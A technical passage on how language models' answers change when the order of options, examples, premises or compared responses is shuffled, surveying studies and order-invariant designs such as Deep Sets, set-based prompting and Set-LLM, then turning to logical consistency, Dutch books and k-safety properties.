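Rotating the list, by repeatedly moving the first item to the end, also produces only 4 orders, although it puts every item in every position once. A model that always picks the option after the longest one, or the first option if the longest is last, gives the same answer under every rotation, but swapping two neighbouring options can change its choice.

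If the requirement allows small changes, these can add up. Suppose each swap of neighbouring items may shift the probability of "yes" by up to 0.02. Reversing four items changes the order of all six pairs, and each swap changes the order of only one pair, so the reversal takes six swaps and may shift the probability by up to 0.12. A model reaches this limit if its probability of "yes" is 0.55 minus 0.02 for each pair out of alphabetical order. It answers "yes" with probability 0.55 when the list is alphabetical and 0.43 when it is reversed. With ten items, a reversal takes 45 swaps, and the limit rises to 0.90.

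### When the letter should move

In a multiple-choice question, the output often refers to a position. Suppose the question asks for the largest planet and the options are A Mars, B Jupiter, C Venus and D Earth. If the tester swaps the first two options, the right answer is still Jupiter, but its letter changes from B to A. The content of the model's choice should be invariant, while the letter should be equivariant, meaning that it moves with the option.

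For a model that gives each letter a score, Bollig's definition of equivariance applies:

for all x and every permutation π: s(π(x)) = π(s(x)),

where x is the list of options and s(x) the list of their scores. Rearranging the options must rearrange the scores in the same way.

The tester has to translate each letter back into the option it stands for before comparing answers. If the tester compared the letters directly, a model that always answers "B" would pass, even though it chooses Jupiter in one order and Mars in the other, and a model that always chooses Jupiter would fail.

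### Worked examples in a prompt

Users often put a few solved examples before the question they want answered, a practice called few-shot prompting. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all 24 orders of four film-review snippets labelled "positive" or "negative" on several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Some orders led to more than 85 per cent accuracy and others to about 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. With most of the bad orders, the model gave nearly every review the same label. How well an order worked with one model also did not predict how well it would work with another. One order gave 88.7 per cent accuracy with the largest GPT-2 and 51.6 per cent with the next largest.

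The accuracy of more recent models varies less with the order of the examples. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, tested GPT-5 nano and open models of up to 27 billion parameters, using ten sets of examples in ten orders each. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points across orders of the same examples and 2.3 points across different examples. With ten orders, a standard deviation of 2 points means a gap of roughly 6 points between the best and the worst, compared with 35 or more in the 2021 experiment, though the tasks differ. For GPT-5 nano, the order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples.

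The effect also depends on the task. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) reordered the examples given to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The result changed on at most 0.5 per cent of school mathematics problems, but on 32 to 54 per cent of programming problems. Some of the changes on programming problems may be harmless, because many different programs can solve the same task, whereas a mathematics problem has one right answer.

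### Premises of an argument

The conclusions that follow from a set of premises don't depend on their order. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested this with invented rules such as "If wozz, then riff", and required a complete proof. They graded each order by the number of neighbouring swaps that separate it from the order in which the proof uses the rules. The grade, Kendall's tau, is 1 for no swaps, 0 for half the maximum and −1 for a complete reversal, which takes 66 swaps for twelve rules. This table shows how often the models produced a valid proof that needed twelve rules:

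| Model | Order of the proof (1) | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Reversed (−1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order they appeared. When the next rule did not yet apply, they often invented the missing fact.

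Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1 to 85.0 per cent. This drop overstates the effect of a typical reordering, because they searched for orders that made a model fail and kept those that left the correct answer unchanged.

The order that works best also differs between models. In *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), putting the more specific of two premises first raised Code Llama 13B's score on one kind of inference from 0 to about 80 per cent but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites earlier research in which people drew different conclusions when the order of the premises changed, and finds that reversing the premises made most of the tested models commit fewer fallacies.

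Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, described queues of 4 to 1,024 people in statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", and asked about the two people at the ends. Shuffling the statements changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. This does not show that models are no longer sensitive to order, because the statements were already in random order before the shuffle. A helpful order was equally likely before and after, so even a model that is very sensitive to order would have about the same average accuracy both times.

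Comparing pairs of answers about the same queue is more informative. Jiang and Zhai also reworded the statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" became "Bob is behind Amy". Compared with shuffling alone, this reduced the share of matching answers by 12.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 9.7 for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so rewording caused disagreements that reordering did not. The task was easier than the invented proofs in one respect, because the person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single statement about that person can settle the question.

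Longer reasoning made GPT-5.4's answers much more consistent. When Jiang and Zhai both shuffled and reworded the statements, its answers matched for 79.2 per cent of queues without reasoning and for 99.4 per cent with high reasoning effort. In a separate test with queues of 2,048 people, which also presented the statements differently, its answers matched for 67 per cent of queues with high effort.

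### Answer options

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, measured how much accuracy could change if someone who knew the answers chose the order of the options for each question. On a test of logical deduction, GPT-4 was right 92.3 per cent of the time with the original orders, 84.2 per cent with the worst and 97.3 per cent with the best. GPT-4 therefore got 13.1 per cent of the questions right in one order and wrong in another. For the older InstructGPT, accuracy on the same test could range from 24.6 to 98.7 per cent, compared with 0 to 100 per cent for a model that always answered "A".

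Many of the affected questions had two plausible answers. For example, the options for a question about what most items in shops are, even when they are on sale, included both "overpriced" and "expensive". When asked whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models replied "yes" for over 94 per cent of the affected questions. If both options are acceptable, a model that switches between them violates invariance without giving a wrong answer.

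Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, moved the right answer to the same letter in every question. LLaMA-30B scored 53.1 per cent with the options in their original order, 68.2 per cent when the answer was always A, and 41.2 per cent when it was always D. GPT-3.5's score ranged from 60.9 per cent when the answer was always D to 74.2 per cent when it was always C.

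A model might favour an option because it comes first or because its letter is A. To separate these causes, Zheng and colleagues measured how much GPT-3.5's accuracy varied with the letter of the right answer, and found a standard deviation of 5.5 points. When they shuffled the letters, so that B might label the first option, the standard deviation was still 5.1. It fell to 1.0 when they removed the letters and had the model answer with the text of an option. GPT-3.5's preference was therefore mostly for certain letters. Some other models still favoured certain positions when there were no letters.

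### Options, passages and images in 2026

For a newer comparison, Paruchuri and colleagues tested 18 models that accept both text and images, as they stood in May 2026. They ran each question with six orders of its options, text passages, ranked documents or images, and counted a flip if at least two of the six answers differed. They translated letters back into options first. For prompts that mix text and images, many of which call for long answers, a judge model decided whether the answers agreed. These are the shares of questions with a flip:

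| Model | Options | Passages | Ranked documents | Images | Text and images mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 13% | 8% | 10% | 25% |
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 9% | 23% | 26% | 15% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% | 24% | 11% | 13% | 26% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 27% | 34% | 29% | 26% | 38% |
| Qwen 3.5 0.8B | 79% | 72% | 41% | 35% | 84% |
| Mean of all 18 models | 36% | 41% | 26% | 24% | 50% |

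More capable models change their answers less often when the input is reordered, but all 18 models changed some answers. As with rewordings, testing more versions of each question can only raise the percentage of questions with changed answers.

Some flips would have happened without reordering. Paruchuri and colleagues ran the two Gemini models six times on identical prompts, at the setting meant to remove random sampling. On medical questions with retrieved passages, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave differing answers for 11 per cent of questions when the order stayed the same and 20 per cent when it changed. The figures for Gemini 3 Flash were 15 and 21 per cent. Reordering therefore explains about half of Gemini 3.1 Pro's flips and less than a third of Gemini 3 Flash's. In another check on the six commercial models, taking the majority of three answers for each order changed the flip rates by at most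 4 percentage points. If most flips were noise, this should have removed many of them.

*Lost in the Middle*, an earlier paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, reported that the position of information in a long prompt affects how models use it. Orders chosen to be difficult can still have very large effects. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) gave models many items in one prompt and varied the position of the items with the most common label. Most models did best when these items came first, and often did worse than chance when they came in the middle or last. Every model's best and worst arrangements differed by at least 40 percentage points, and Llama 4 Maverick's differed by around 90.

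Order matters less when the right choice is clear. In one of Paruchuri and colleagues' tests, the two Gemini models had to choose a software tool from a list of descriptions. When the request clearly matched one tool, reordering the list did not change the choice in any of 200 cases. In a harder set, reordering changed the choice in more than half of the cases.

### Candidates shown to a judge

People often use a language model to compare two responses and choose the better one. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) requires the verdict to reverse when the responses change places:

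J(Q, A₁, A₂) = −J(Q, A₂, A₁).

Here Q is the question, and J is 1 if the judge prefers the response shown first, −1 if it prefers the other, and 0 for a tie. The property is equivariance for two items. On 1,120 pairs of responses, Llama 3 8B violated it 76.2 per cent of the time, a small Qwen 3 model 44.4 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 25.3 per cent.

A judge that must always choose a winner cannot satisfy this requirement for every pair. If the two responses are identical, swapping them leaves the prompt unchanged, so a deterministic judge gives the same verdict both times. The formula then reduces to J = −J, which holds only for a tie. A judge that always declares a tie satisfies the requirement but is useless for comparing responses.

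When judges violate this property, they often favor one position. *BayesJudge* (2026) gave judges pairs of summaries in both orders and examined the cases where they did not consistently prefer the same summary. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 such cases, and it chose whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o mini had 329 and chose whichever came second in 273. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142 and was less one-sided, choosing whichever came second in 68 and whichever came first in 38.

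According to a survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position affects judges most when the responses are close in quality. This matters for a leaderboard, because a system whose responses always appear second would win most of the close comparisons against equally good rivals. (A judge can also be consistent about every pair and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a failure of logical consistency.)

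The order of a written rubric can affect how judges grade responses against it. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings from one fixed order with rankings balanced across orders. For GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least overall bias, the top-ranked response changed in 21 to 38 per cent of cases.

### When order carries meaning

The equivalence relation is exact, but it applies to lists, and a list of sentences doesn't show whether its order matters. Chen and colleagues left out mathematics problems that follow a series of events, because reordering them would change the answer. One problem they kept shows how hard it can be to tell whether order matters. Thomas withdraws 1,000 dollars in 20-dollar bills and, after getting home, spends half of the remaining bills. He then triples his money and converts it all to 5-dollar bills. The last sentence before the question is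 "He lost 10 bills while getting home." All four models failed this version. In the answer printed in the paper, the model subtracts the 10 bills at the end and gets 290. The intended answer is 240, because Thomas lost the bills before spending half of the rest. The words "while getting home" make this clear, but readers usually expect a story to follow the order of events, so the reordered problem is harder for people too.

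Some prompts contain words that refer to order, so reordering the input can change the question. In "Here are two cities: Rome, Oslo. What is the population of the latter?", exchanging the cities changes which population is asked for. Reordering answer options can likewise change the meaning of an option that reads "both A and B". Paruchuri and colleagues excluded questions that refer to the position of an image, which removed 52 of the 70 questions in one of their two sets of image questions.

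The order of instructions matters if they conflict. "Use metric units" and "keep it short" can come in either order. If a user writes "Answer in French" and later "Answer in English", most people would take the second as a correction, so reversing the two would change the request.

A prompt with four solved problems can present them in any order, but each step in a solution may use the result of the one before. A tester can therefore reorder the solved problems but must keep the steps within each solution in their original order.

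Ranked documents are the most debatable inputs in the 2026 comparison. A search engine puts the documents it rates most relevant first, so their order is evidence about which to trust. If two documents contradict each other, a model that relies on the higher-ranked one is using this evidence, so its answer should be allowed to change when someone shuffles the ranking. If the prompt also describes the documents as sorted by relevance, shuffling them makes that description false.

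Labelling the items with their order can often remove the difficulty. If every document is labelled with its rank and every message with its date, shuffling them loses no information, so it is fair to require a model to give the same answer. Labelling also makes the requirement more demanding, because the model has to use the labels and ignore the positions.

Someone therefore has to declare which parts of a prompt form a set. For a multiple-choice test, they could declare that the options form a set, that the question comes first, and that no option refers to another's position. Like a published list of approved paraphrases, this declaration gives an ordinary 2-safety specification, but it covers every prompt built from the same template, not only listed pairs. Designers of models that ignore order by construction need the same declaration. A mistaken declaration also affects every prompt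 built from the template. If a hospital declares a patient's undated notes to be a set, it requires the model to give the same answer whether a fever began before or after an operation.

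## Model designs that ignore order

Once someone declares which parts of an input form a set, engineers can build a model whose output cannot depend on the order of those parts. As with networks that are monotonic by design, nobody has to search for pairs of runs that violate the requirement. Most of these designs use sums, which are the same in any order.

### Adding up the items

Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, compute the output for a set of items x₁, …, xₙ as

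f(x₁, …, xₙ) = ρ(φ(x₁) + … + φ(xₙ)).

The network φ turns each item into a list of numbers. The model f adds up these lists, and another network, ρ, computes the output from the total. Reordering the items only reorders the terms of the sum, so f is permutation invariant whatever φ and ρ are.

Suppose the task is to find the larger of two numbers, and φ(x) = (x, x²). For 3 and 5, the total is (3 + 5, 9 + 25) = (8, 34), and it is the same for 5 and 3. If we write the total as (s, q), the function

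ρ(s, q) = (s + √(2q − s²)) / 2

gives (8 + √(68 − 64)) / 2 = 5. This works because 2q − s² is the square of the difference between the two numbers. With φ(x) = x, the total would be only 8, which is also the sum of 4 and 4, so ρ could not tell the two cases apart.

Zaheer and colleagues proved that every permutation-invariant function of a set has this form if the items come from a countable collection, such as all possible texts. They number the possible items and have item n add 4⁻ⁿ to the total. The base-4 digits of the total then show which items are present, so ρ can assign the right output to each total. For real numbers, they proved the result only for continuous functions and sets of a fixed size. *On Deep Set Learning and the Choice of Aggregations* (2019) gives a later version, in which a total made up of p numbers is enough for continuous functions of sets of up to p numbers. The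 example above has p = 2.

The theorem shows that suitable φ and ρ exist, but training may not find them. In *Set Transformer*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained several networks to output the largest number in a set. The average error was 1.90 for a network that added up the values of φ and 0.14 for one that took their maximum, although both networks are exactly invariant.

### Attention without positions

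In Deep Sets, φ processes each item separately, which makes it hard to learn tasks that depend on comparing items. Attention layers, the main component of current language models, compute each item's output as a weighted average over all the items, where each weight depends on how well that item matches the one being processed.

For example, let the items be single numbers, and let the weight that item a gives to item b be proportional to e^(ab). In the list (0, 1), the item 0 gives both items equal weight, so its output is 0.50. The item 1 gives weight 0.27 to 0 and 0.73 to 1, so its output is 0.73. The layer turns (0, 1) into (0.50, 0.73) and (1, 0) into (0.73, 0.50). It is equivariant because reordering the items reorders the outputs in the same way, and so is a stack of such layers.

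Averaging the outputs gives 0.62 in either order, so this last step, called pooling, makes the whole model invariant. The Set Transformer pools with another attention step, in which a trained vector that belongs to no item determines the weights. Its error in finding the largest number was 0.21.

Comparing every item with every other takes n² comparisons for n items. Lee and colleagues also offer a layer that reduces this to about 2nm by passing information through m trained vectors. With 1,000 items and 20 vectors, that is 40,000 comparisons instead of a million.

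### How order enters a language model

An ordinary language model also consists of attention layers, but two features make its output depend on order. Its position encodings change each token's vector or attention weights according to the token's place in the prompt. Its causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. If "Jupiter" follows "Mars", the vectors for "Jupiter" depend on "Mars", but not the other way round.

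*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) cites a proof that a model without position encodings can still reconstruct the order of its tokens from the causal mask alone. The mask lets the first token attend to one token, the second to two, and so on.

In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) modified LLaVA-1.5, a model that accepts text and images. They gave each answer option a fixed place that depended on its content, and used these places for the position encodings, the mask or both. The unmodified model gave the same answer in all 24 orders of the options for 49 per cent of 75 questions. This fell to 20 per cent when they fixed only the positions and 27 per cent when they fixed only the mask, but rose to 96 per cent when they fixed both.

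### Set-based prompting

McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, remove both sources of order from a trained model without training it further. Their method, set-based prompting, works as follows for a question with several answer options:

1. The user marks where each option begins and ends.
2. The software numbers the tokens of every option from the same starting position. If the question occupies positions 1 to 6, every option starts at position 7. The text after the options continues from the end of the longest one.
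3. The software changes the mask so that a token in an option can use the question and the earlier tokens of its own option, but no other option.
4. The text after the options can use everything before it, as usual.

Reordering the options then does not change any token's position or which tokens it can use. Each token therefore has the same vectors in the first layer, and so in every later layer. The text after the options depends on a weighted sum of these vectors, which is the same in any order.

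The method needs slightly less computation because fewer tokens attend to each other, but it requires access to the model's internal code. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared its accuracy with that of all 24 ordinary orders on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions. For the Llama 2 models, its accuracy was at or above the lower quartile of the 24 orders. For Llama 3, it was as low as that of the worst order. One likely reason is that these models were never trained on inputs in which several tokens share a position. *Order Independence With Finetuning* (2025) therefore trains models further on such inputs.

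The guarantee applies to options without letter or number labels. If a user shuffles labeled options and then labels them again in order, "A. Mars" may become "B. Mars". This changes the option's text, so the new prompt is not a reordering of the same segments.

### Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer adapt a language model in four steps and then fine-tune it:

1. They remove the position encodings.
2. They replace the causal mask with one that lets all tokens in the prompt use each other. The model now ignores the order of the words as well as the order of the options.
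3. They add position encodings again, but number every option from the same starting position.
4. They prevent tokens in different options from using each other directly.

The model is already invariant after the third step, but it can mix up the contents of different segments. Suppose a prompt contains the set "Paris is great" and "London is awful". The last word has the same position in both segments, so swapping "great" and "awful" gives the same words at the same positions, and the model cannot distinguish the two prompts. To prevent this, the fourth step links each word to its segment.

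The table shows the results for Gemma 2B, a model with about two billion parameters, on science questions that mostly have four options.

| Model | Runs per question | Accuracy, average over orders | Right in every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1 | 55.2% | 23.7% |
| After step 1 | 1 | 35.7% | 14.8% |
| After step 2 | 1 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| After step 3 | 1 | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| After step 4 (Set-LLM) | 1 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
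| Unmodified, majority vote over all orders | 24 | 58.9% | 58.9% |

Set-LLM almost matched the majority vote with a single run. When both versions of the model first received extra training on general instructions, Set-LLM reached 65.0 per cent and the unmodified model averaged 56.3 per cent. Testing took 365 seconds for Set-LLM, 358 for the unmodified model and 8,621 for the majority vote.

Across five models and four datasets, Set-LLM beat the unmodified model's average in 18 of 20 cases and the majority vote in 16. However, the largest model had eight billion parameters, and Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned a separate model for each dataset. Their results do not show how the changes would affect a general-purpose chatbot.

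### Designs from 2026

*Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) studies models that output a probability for each option in one pass instead of writing text. Software can use such models to route a customer's request or choose an agent's next tool. The paper compares several methods on the same 1.7-billion-parameter model. One of them, tree attention, uses shared positions and the same kind of mask as set-based prompting.

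These are averages over seven datasets. The drop is the average accuracy minus the share of questions answered correctly in every tested order. Liu and colleagues tested only as many orders as there were options, so the true drop may be larger for methods without a guarantee.

| Method | Average accuracy | Drop | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 67.9% | 10.4 points | no |
| Correction for position bias (PriDe) | 67.9% | 12.5 points | no |
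| Training on shuffled options, two passes | 68.6% | 9.8 points | no |
| Average over eight random orders | 68.7% | 3.5 points | no |
| Shortlist, then average over its rotations | 68.5% | 0 | yes |
| Each option encoded without the question | 60.5% | 0 | yes |
| Tree attention, no extra training | 66.8% | 0 | yes |
| Tree attention, used in training | 67.9% | 0 | yes |

Training with tree attention gave the guarantee without lowering average accuracy. Encoding each option without the question lowered average accuracy by over 7 points. This method did especially badly on questions with a negation, such as "which is NOT", answering 44.4 per cent correctly, compared with 68.0 per cent for the unmodified model. The shortlist method was accurate but slow, with a median response time of 2.8 seconds on a dataset with 151 options, compared with 0.04 seconds for tree attention.

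An invariant model can still be less accurate than one that is sensitive to order. Liu and colleagues also trained a tree-attention model with four billion parameters, which averaged 74.3 per cent accuracy. D3-mini, a released model of similar size, averaged 78.9 per cent and got 72.7 per cent of questions right in every tested order. The two models had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of invariance on accuracy.

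Blocking attention between segments can also discard information that the model needs. Cheng and colleagues wanted a model to give the same answer whether an image came before or after the question about it. Qwen2.5-VL averaged 56.5 per cent on one dataset when they blocked attention between the image and the question, and 79.9 per cent when they let the two attend to each other. The second version is also invariant to order in exact arithmetic, because the mask treats both segments alike.

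### Averaging over orders

People who cannot change a model's code can run it on several orders and average the results. For n items, the average probability of answer a over all orders is

p̄(a) = (1/n!) · Σ p(a | π), summed over all n! permutations π.

This average is exactly invariant because starting from a different order only rearranges the terms of the sum. The number of calls quickly becomes impractical:

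| Method | Calls for 4 items | Calls for 8 items | Exactly invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all orders | 24 | 40,320 | yes |
| Average over all rotations | 4 | 8 | only under rotation |
| Average over m random orders | m | m | no |
| Sort the items first | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Shared positions and blocked attention | 1 | 1 | yes |

Liu and colleagues found that averaging over two, four and eight random orders reduced the drop from 10.4 points to 7.0, 5.0 and 3.5. On questions with ten options, averaging over all ten rotations left a drop of 8.7 points, while eight random orders left 7.8. Rotations probably helped less because they leave most options followed by the same option as before.

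A majority vote over all orders takes as much computation as the full average but also needs a rule for ties. Egressy and Stühmer choose among tied options at random, so two runs can still differ. *DeciForm* (2026) requires ties to be broken by the content of the options instead of their position.

*DeciForm* also describes sorting the items into a fixed order, such as alphabetical, before passing them to the model. Every ordering of the same items then produces the same prompt, so the answer cannot depend on the order the user chose. This takes one model call and works with any deterministic model, but it does not remove the model's preference for certain positions. For example, if a judge model tends to pick whichever job applicant comes first and the program sorts applicants by surname, the system will always favour Adams over Young. It satisfies permutation invariance but is still unfair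 in the way people hoped the requirement would prevent.

### Correcting for a preferred position

Calibration methods try to measure and remove a model's preference for certain positions. Zheng and colleagues proposed one such method, PriDe, in their 2023 study of multiple-choice questions. It estimates the preference by asking a small share of the questions, typically 5 per cent, with their options in several orders. It then divides each reported probability by the estimated preference. Most questions therefore need only one call to the model, whether they have four options or eight.

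Suppose a model tends to give the first of two options a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, regardless of content. On a particular question, it gives them 0.55 and 0.45. Dividing each probability by the model's usual probability for that position gives 0.92 and 1.13, or about 0.45 and 0.55 after rescaling, so the corrected answer is the second option.

The correction works if the preference is the same for every question. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, PriDe increased the average drop from 10.4 to 12.5 points, and another calibration method left it unchanged. They conclude that the effect of order in their model depends mostly on the question, so a single correction for each position cannot remove it. The estimates were probably also noisy on the smaller datasets.

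### Order inside segments and in the answer

A design that ignores too much order loses the meaning of the text. After the second step of Set-LLM, the model cannot distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", and its accuracy was only 7 points above guessing. The later steps restore the order of words inside each segment. The guarantee covers only the order of the declared segments, so rewording an option can still change the answer.

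If a user asks an invariant model for a summary of three reports, the model produces the same distribution over summaries whatever order the reports come in, but each summary must still mention one report first. The model may consistently put the same report first because of its content.

Text that stays the same however the inputs are ordered cannot refer correctly to positions in the prompt. The sentence "the second report is the most reliable" will be wrong for some orders, so the model has to name the report instead. A model that scores each option avoids this problem because the scores can be reordered with the options.

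### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so the order of additions can change the sum. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If the computer rounds after every step, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Reordering the options can change the order of additions inside the model.

Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of numerical precision in LLaVA-1.5 with shared positions and blocked attention. In bfloat16, the model gave the same answer in all 24 orders for 93.3 per cent of the 75 questions. With 32-bit numbers, this rose to 100 per cent, although the probabilities still differed slightly. Egressy and Stühmer also found no inconsistencies when they ran Set-LLM with 32-bit numbers.

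Higher precision makes a changed answer less likely but does not rule it out, because a tiny difference can decide between two nearly tied options. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) adds that the order of additions can change with the shape of the batch, the group of inputs that the hardware processes together. The proof therefore shows that the mathematical function is invariant, but two runs of the program may still violate that invariance. Cheng and colleagues removed the remaining differences by having the program process the options in an order determined by their content. Even in bfloat16, all 24 orders then gave the same answer to every question, with no measured difference in the probabilities.

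## Logical consistency across three or more queries

A reworded or reordered question is still the same question, so two answers are enough to show a violation. Answers to different questions can also conflict. If a model says that Ann is older than Ben, that Ben is older than Cal and that Cal is older than Ann, at least one answer is wrong. Answers are logically consistent if they can all be true together. The number of answers needed to show an inconsistency depends on how the questions are logically related.

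| Relation | Answers that conflict | Smallest k |
|---|---|---|
| Logical truth | "no" to "p or not p" | 1 |
| Negation | "yes" to p, "yes" to "not p" | 2 |
| Conjunction | "yes" to p, "yes" to q, "no" to "p and q" | 3 |
| Transitivity | A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A | 3 |
| Addition law | probabilities for A, B, "A and B" and "A or B" that do not add up | 4 |

If a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it violates transitivity, but detecting this takes all three answers because any two fit some ranking. For example, the first two fit the ranking A, B, C. Ordinary software can break transitivity too. Sousa and Dillig's *Cartesian Hoare Logic for Verifying k-Safety Properties* reprints a program from an online forum that ranks poker hands. The program treats two hands as equal if each has three of a kind and no pair. But if either hand is a full house (three cards of one rank and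 two of another), it compares only the ranks of the threes. Three kings therefore tie with three twos, but three kings beat a full house with three sevens and three twos lose to it. No ranking fits all three results, although any two fit one.

Sousa and Dillig also list associativity, which takes four runs. If a model merges reports two at a time, merging a with b and then the result with c should give the same output as merging b with c and then a with the result. Each side of the comparison takes two runs.

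### Four probabilities that do not fit together

Suppose a model gives P(A) = 0.6, P(B) = 0.5, P(A and B) = 0.3 and P(A or B) = 0.7. The addition law of probability requires

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The right-hand side is 0.8, so the model's last answer is 0.1 too low. Yet any three of the four answers are possible together. Each row of this table leaves out one answer and gives the four possible outcomes probabilities that match the other three.

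| Answer left out | Value it would need | Only A | Only B | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(A or B) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| P(A and B) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| P(B) | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| P(A) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

A model that obeys the probability laws could therefore give any three of these answers, and only all four together show a violation.

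This assumes that the answers are exact. If the model rounds to one decimal place, its unrounded probabilities could be 0.56, 0.46, 0.30 and 0.72, which obey the law. A tester who allows for rounding has to accept gaps of up to 0.2, because each of the four numbers can be off by up to 0.05.

### Turning the gap into a sure loss

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, de Finetti (1937), in *La prévision*, identified degrees of belief with betting prices. Someone who gives A a probability of 0.6 should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if A is true. If the prices break the probability laws, a bookmaker can combine tickets into a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. For the four probabilities above, it works like this:

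1. The bookmaker sells the model one ticket on A and one on B. The model pays 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 dollars.
2. The bookmaker buys from the model one ticket on "A and B" and one on "A or B". The model receives 0.30 + 0.70 = 1.00 dollar.
3. If A and B are both true, the model collects two dollars on its tickets and pays out two dollars on the bookmaker's. If only one is true, it collects one dollar and pays out one. If neither is true, no ticket pays.

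The payouts cancel in every outcome, so the model loses 10 cents. If its answer for "A or B" had been 0.9, the bookmaker would have reversed the trades.

Two bets can be enough to guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone gives both a statement and its negation a probability of 0.51, and so pays 1.02 dollars for two tickets that together return one dollar. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse theorem, which says roughly that prices that obey the probability laws never allow a guaranteed loss. Therefore, in the four-answer example, no set of bets on only three of the statements can guarantee a loss.

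The example shows a fault in the model even if nobody bets. The tickets on A and B together pay exactly what the other two tickets pay, but the model's probabilities make the first pair worth 1.10 dollars and the second 1.00. Nobody has to accept these bets, and most language models do not bet at all. A bookmaker could even trade in the wrong direction by mistake and give the model a sure gain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the trouble with incoherent probabilities cannot be that they actually lead to losses.

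### A contradiction that needs every answer

For every k from 2 upwards, some inconsistency takes exactly k answers to show. Let p₁, …, pₖ₋₁ be statements about unrelated facts, such as whether each of k − 1 lamps is on. A model says "yes" to each of them and "no" to the statement that all of them are true. These k answers are inconsistent, but any k − 1 of them can be true together:

- If we leave out the "no", the remaining answers are true when every lamp is on.
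- If we leave out the answer about one lamp, the remaining answers are true when that lamp is off and all the others are on.

A consistent model could therefore have given any k − 1 of the answers, so k − 1 answers are not enough to prove a violation. Consistency on this list of questions is a k-safety property, but not a j-safety property for any j < k.

Requiring all of a model's answers to be jointly consistent, while allowing it to decline some questions, is not a k-safety property for any fixed k. For example, k = 10 is too small for a model that says "yes" to ten logically independent statements, denies that all ten are true and declines every other question, because it takes all eleven answers to show the inconsistency. The secret-sharing rule that Clarkson and Schneider describe also has no fixed k if the number of shares is unlimited.

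If the answers are sentences of first-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there is", a finite set of them is still enough to demonstrate any violation. The compactness theorem states that if every finite subset of a set of first-order sentences can be true together, then so can the whole set, so any inconsistent set must contain a finite inconsistent subset. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement hypersafety if a finite set of traces is enough to demonstrate each violation, whether or not one limit on the size of that set holds for all violations. Joint consistency in first-order logic is therefore hypersafety, but not k-safety for any k.

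Answers in English can contradict each other as an infinite set even when every finite subset is consistent. Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a bridge will ever collapse, but "no" when asked whether it will collapse on day 1, day 2 and every later day. Any finite number of these answers can be true together, because the bridge might collapse on a day they don't cover, but they cannot all be true. The compactness theorem does not apply here because first-order logic cannot express that the days are exactly 1, 2, 3 and so on.

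Someone who reports a finite violation may also have to supply a proof that the answers contradict each other, because no algorithm can decide for every finite set of first-order sentences whether the set is consistent. A computer can check the supplied proof, so a regulator can confirm the complaint without finding one.

### Asking more questions to shorten the contradiction

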